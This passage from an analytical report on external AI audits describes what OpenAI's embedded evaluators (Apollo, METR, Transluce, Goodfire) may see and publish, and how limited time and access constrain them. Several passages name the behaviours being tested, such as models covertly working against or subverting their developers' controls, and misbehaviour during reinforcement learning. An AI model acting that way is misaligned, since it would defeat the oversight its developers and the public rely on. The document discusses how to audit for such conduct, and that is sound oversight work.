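Keeping the team isolated would be difficult, since they would soon hear about any famous failure in the news. The developer could let them work away from its offices for a few months and exclude any fault the press had covered. This design would cost far less than delaying a launch, and the company could still fix the public product whenever users reported a problem.

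The developer's own summary of these records would have the same weakness as OpenAI's replays, so outsiders need access to the records themselves. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who defended the handling of GPT-2, now leads AVERI, an organisation that promotes audits of AI companies. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, in its founding framework, defines four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits depend on deep access.

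METR has already had access at several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR worked under worse terms in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

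### What OpenAI's embedded evaluators may see and publish

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will examine its models from inside the company. Their access comes closest to what the protocol requires, but it varies widely between organisations.

| Organisation | What it will study | What it may see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and approved staff |
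| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and approved researchers |
| Goodfire | How to monitor and debug models during training | The internal workings of models, through Goodfire's own software |

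Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed terms. It says that a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and test claims the team has stated in advance, for instance that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. These claims are close to registered predictions, because evidence could show them to be false.

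Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects what readers can check. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi. Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. These terms are better than those of the summer review, in which METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and the public a broad summary, and had no right to disclose what OpenAI had removed.

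The other agreements allow less. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and it can't publish its results for models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire will publish some findings, but it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say these terms fall well short of it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That could happen, since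 Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results influence release decisions.

Time may be as serious a constraint as access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the researchers acknowledged this limitation in their own report.

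These assessments could produce good evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, but as they stand they can't test iterative deployment. They cover only training and internal use, so none of the four organisations will follow a model through its public launch and record which failures appear only then. Extending one assessment by a few months, with access to the log of failures that users report, would supply much of the missing comparison between failures found before launch and those found after.
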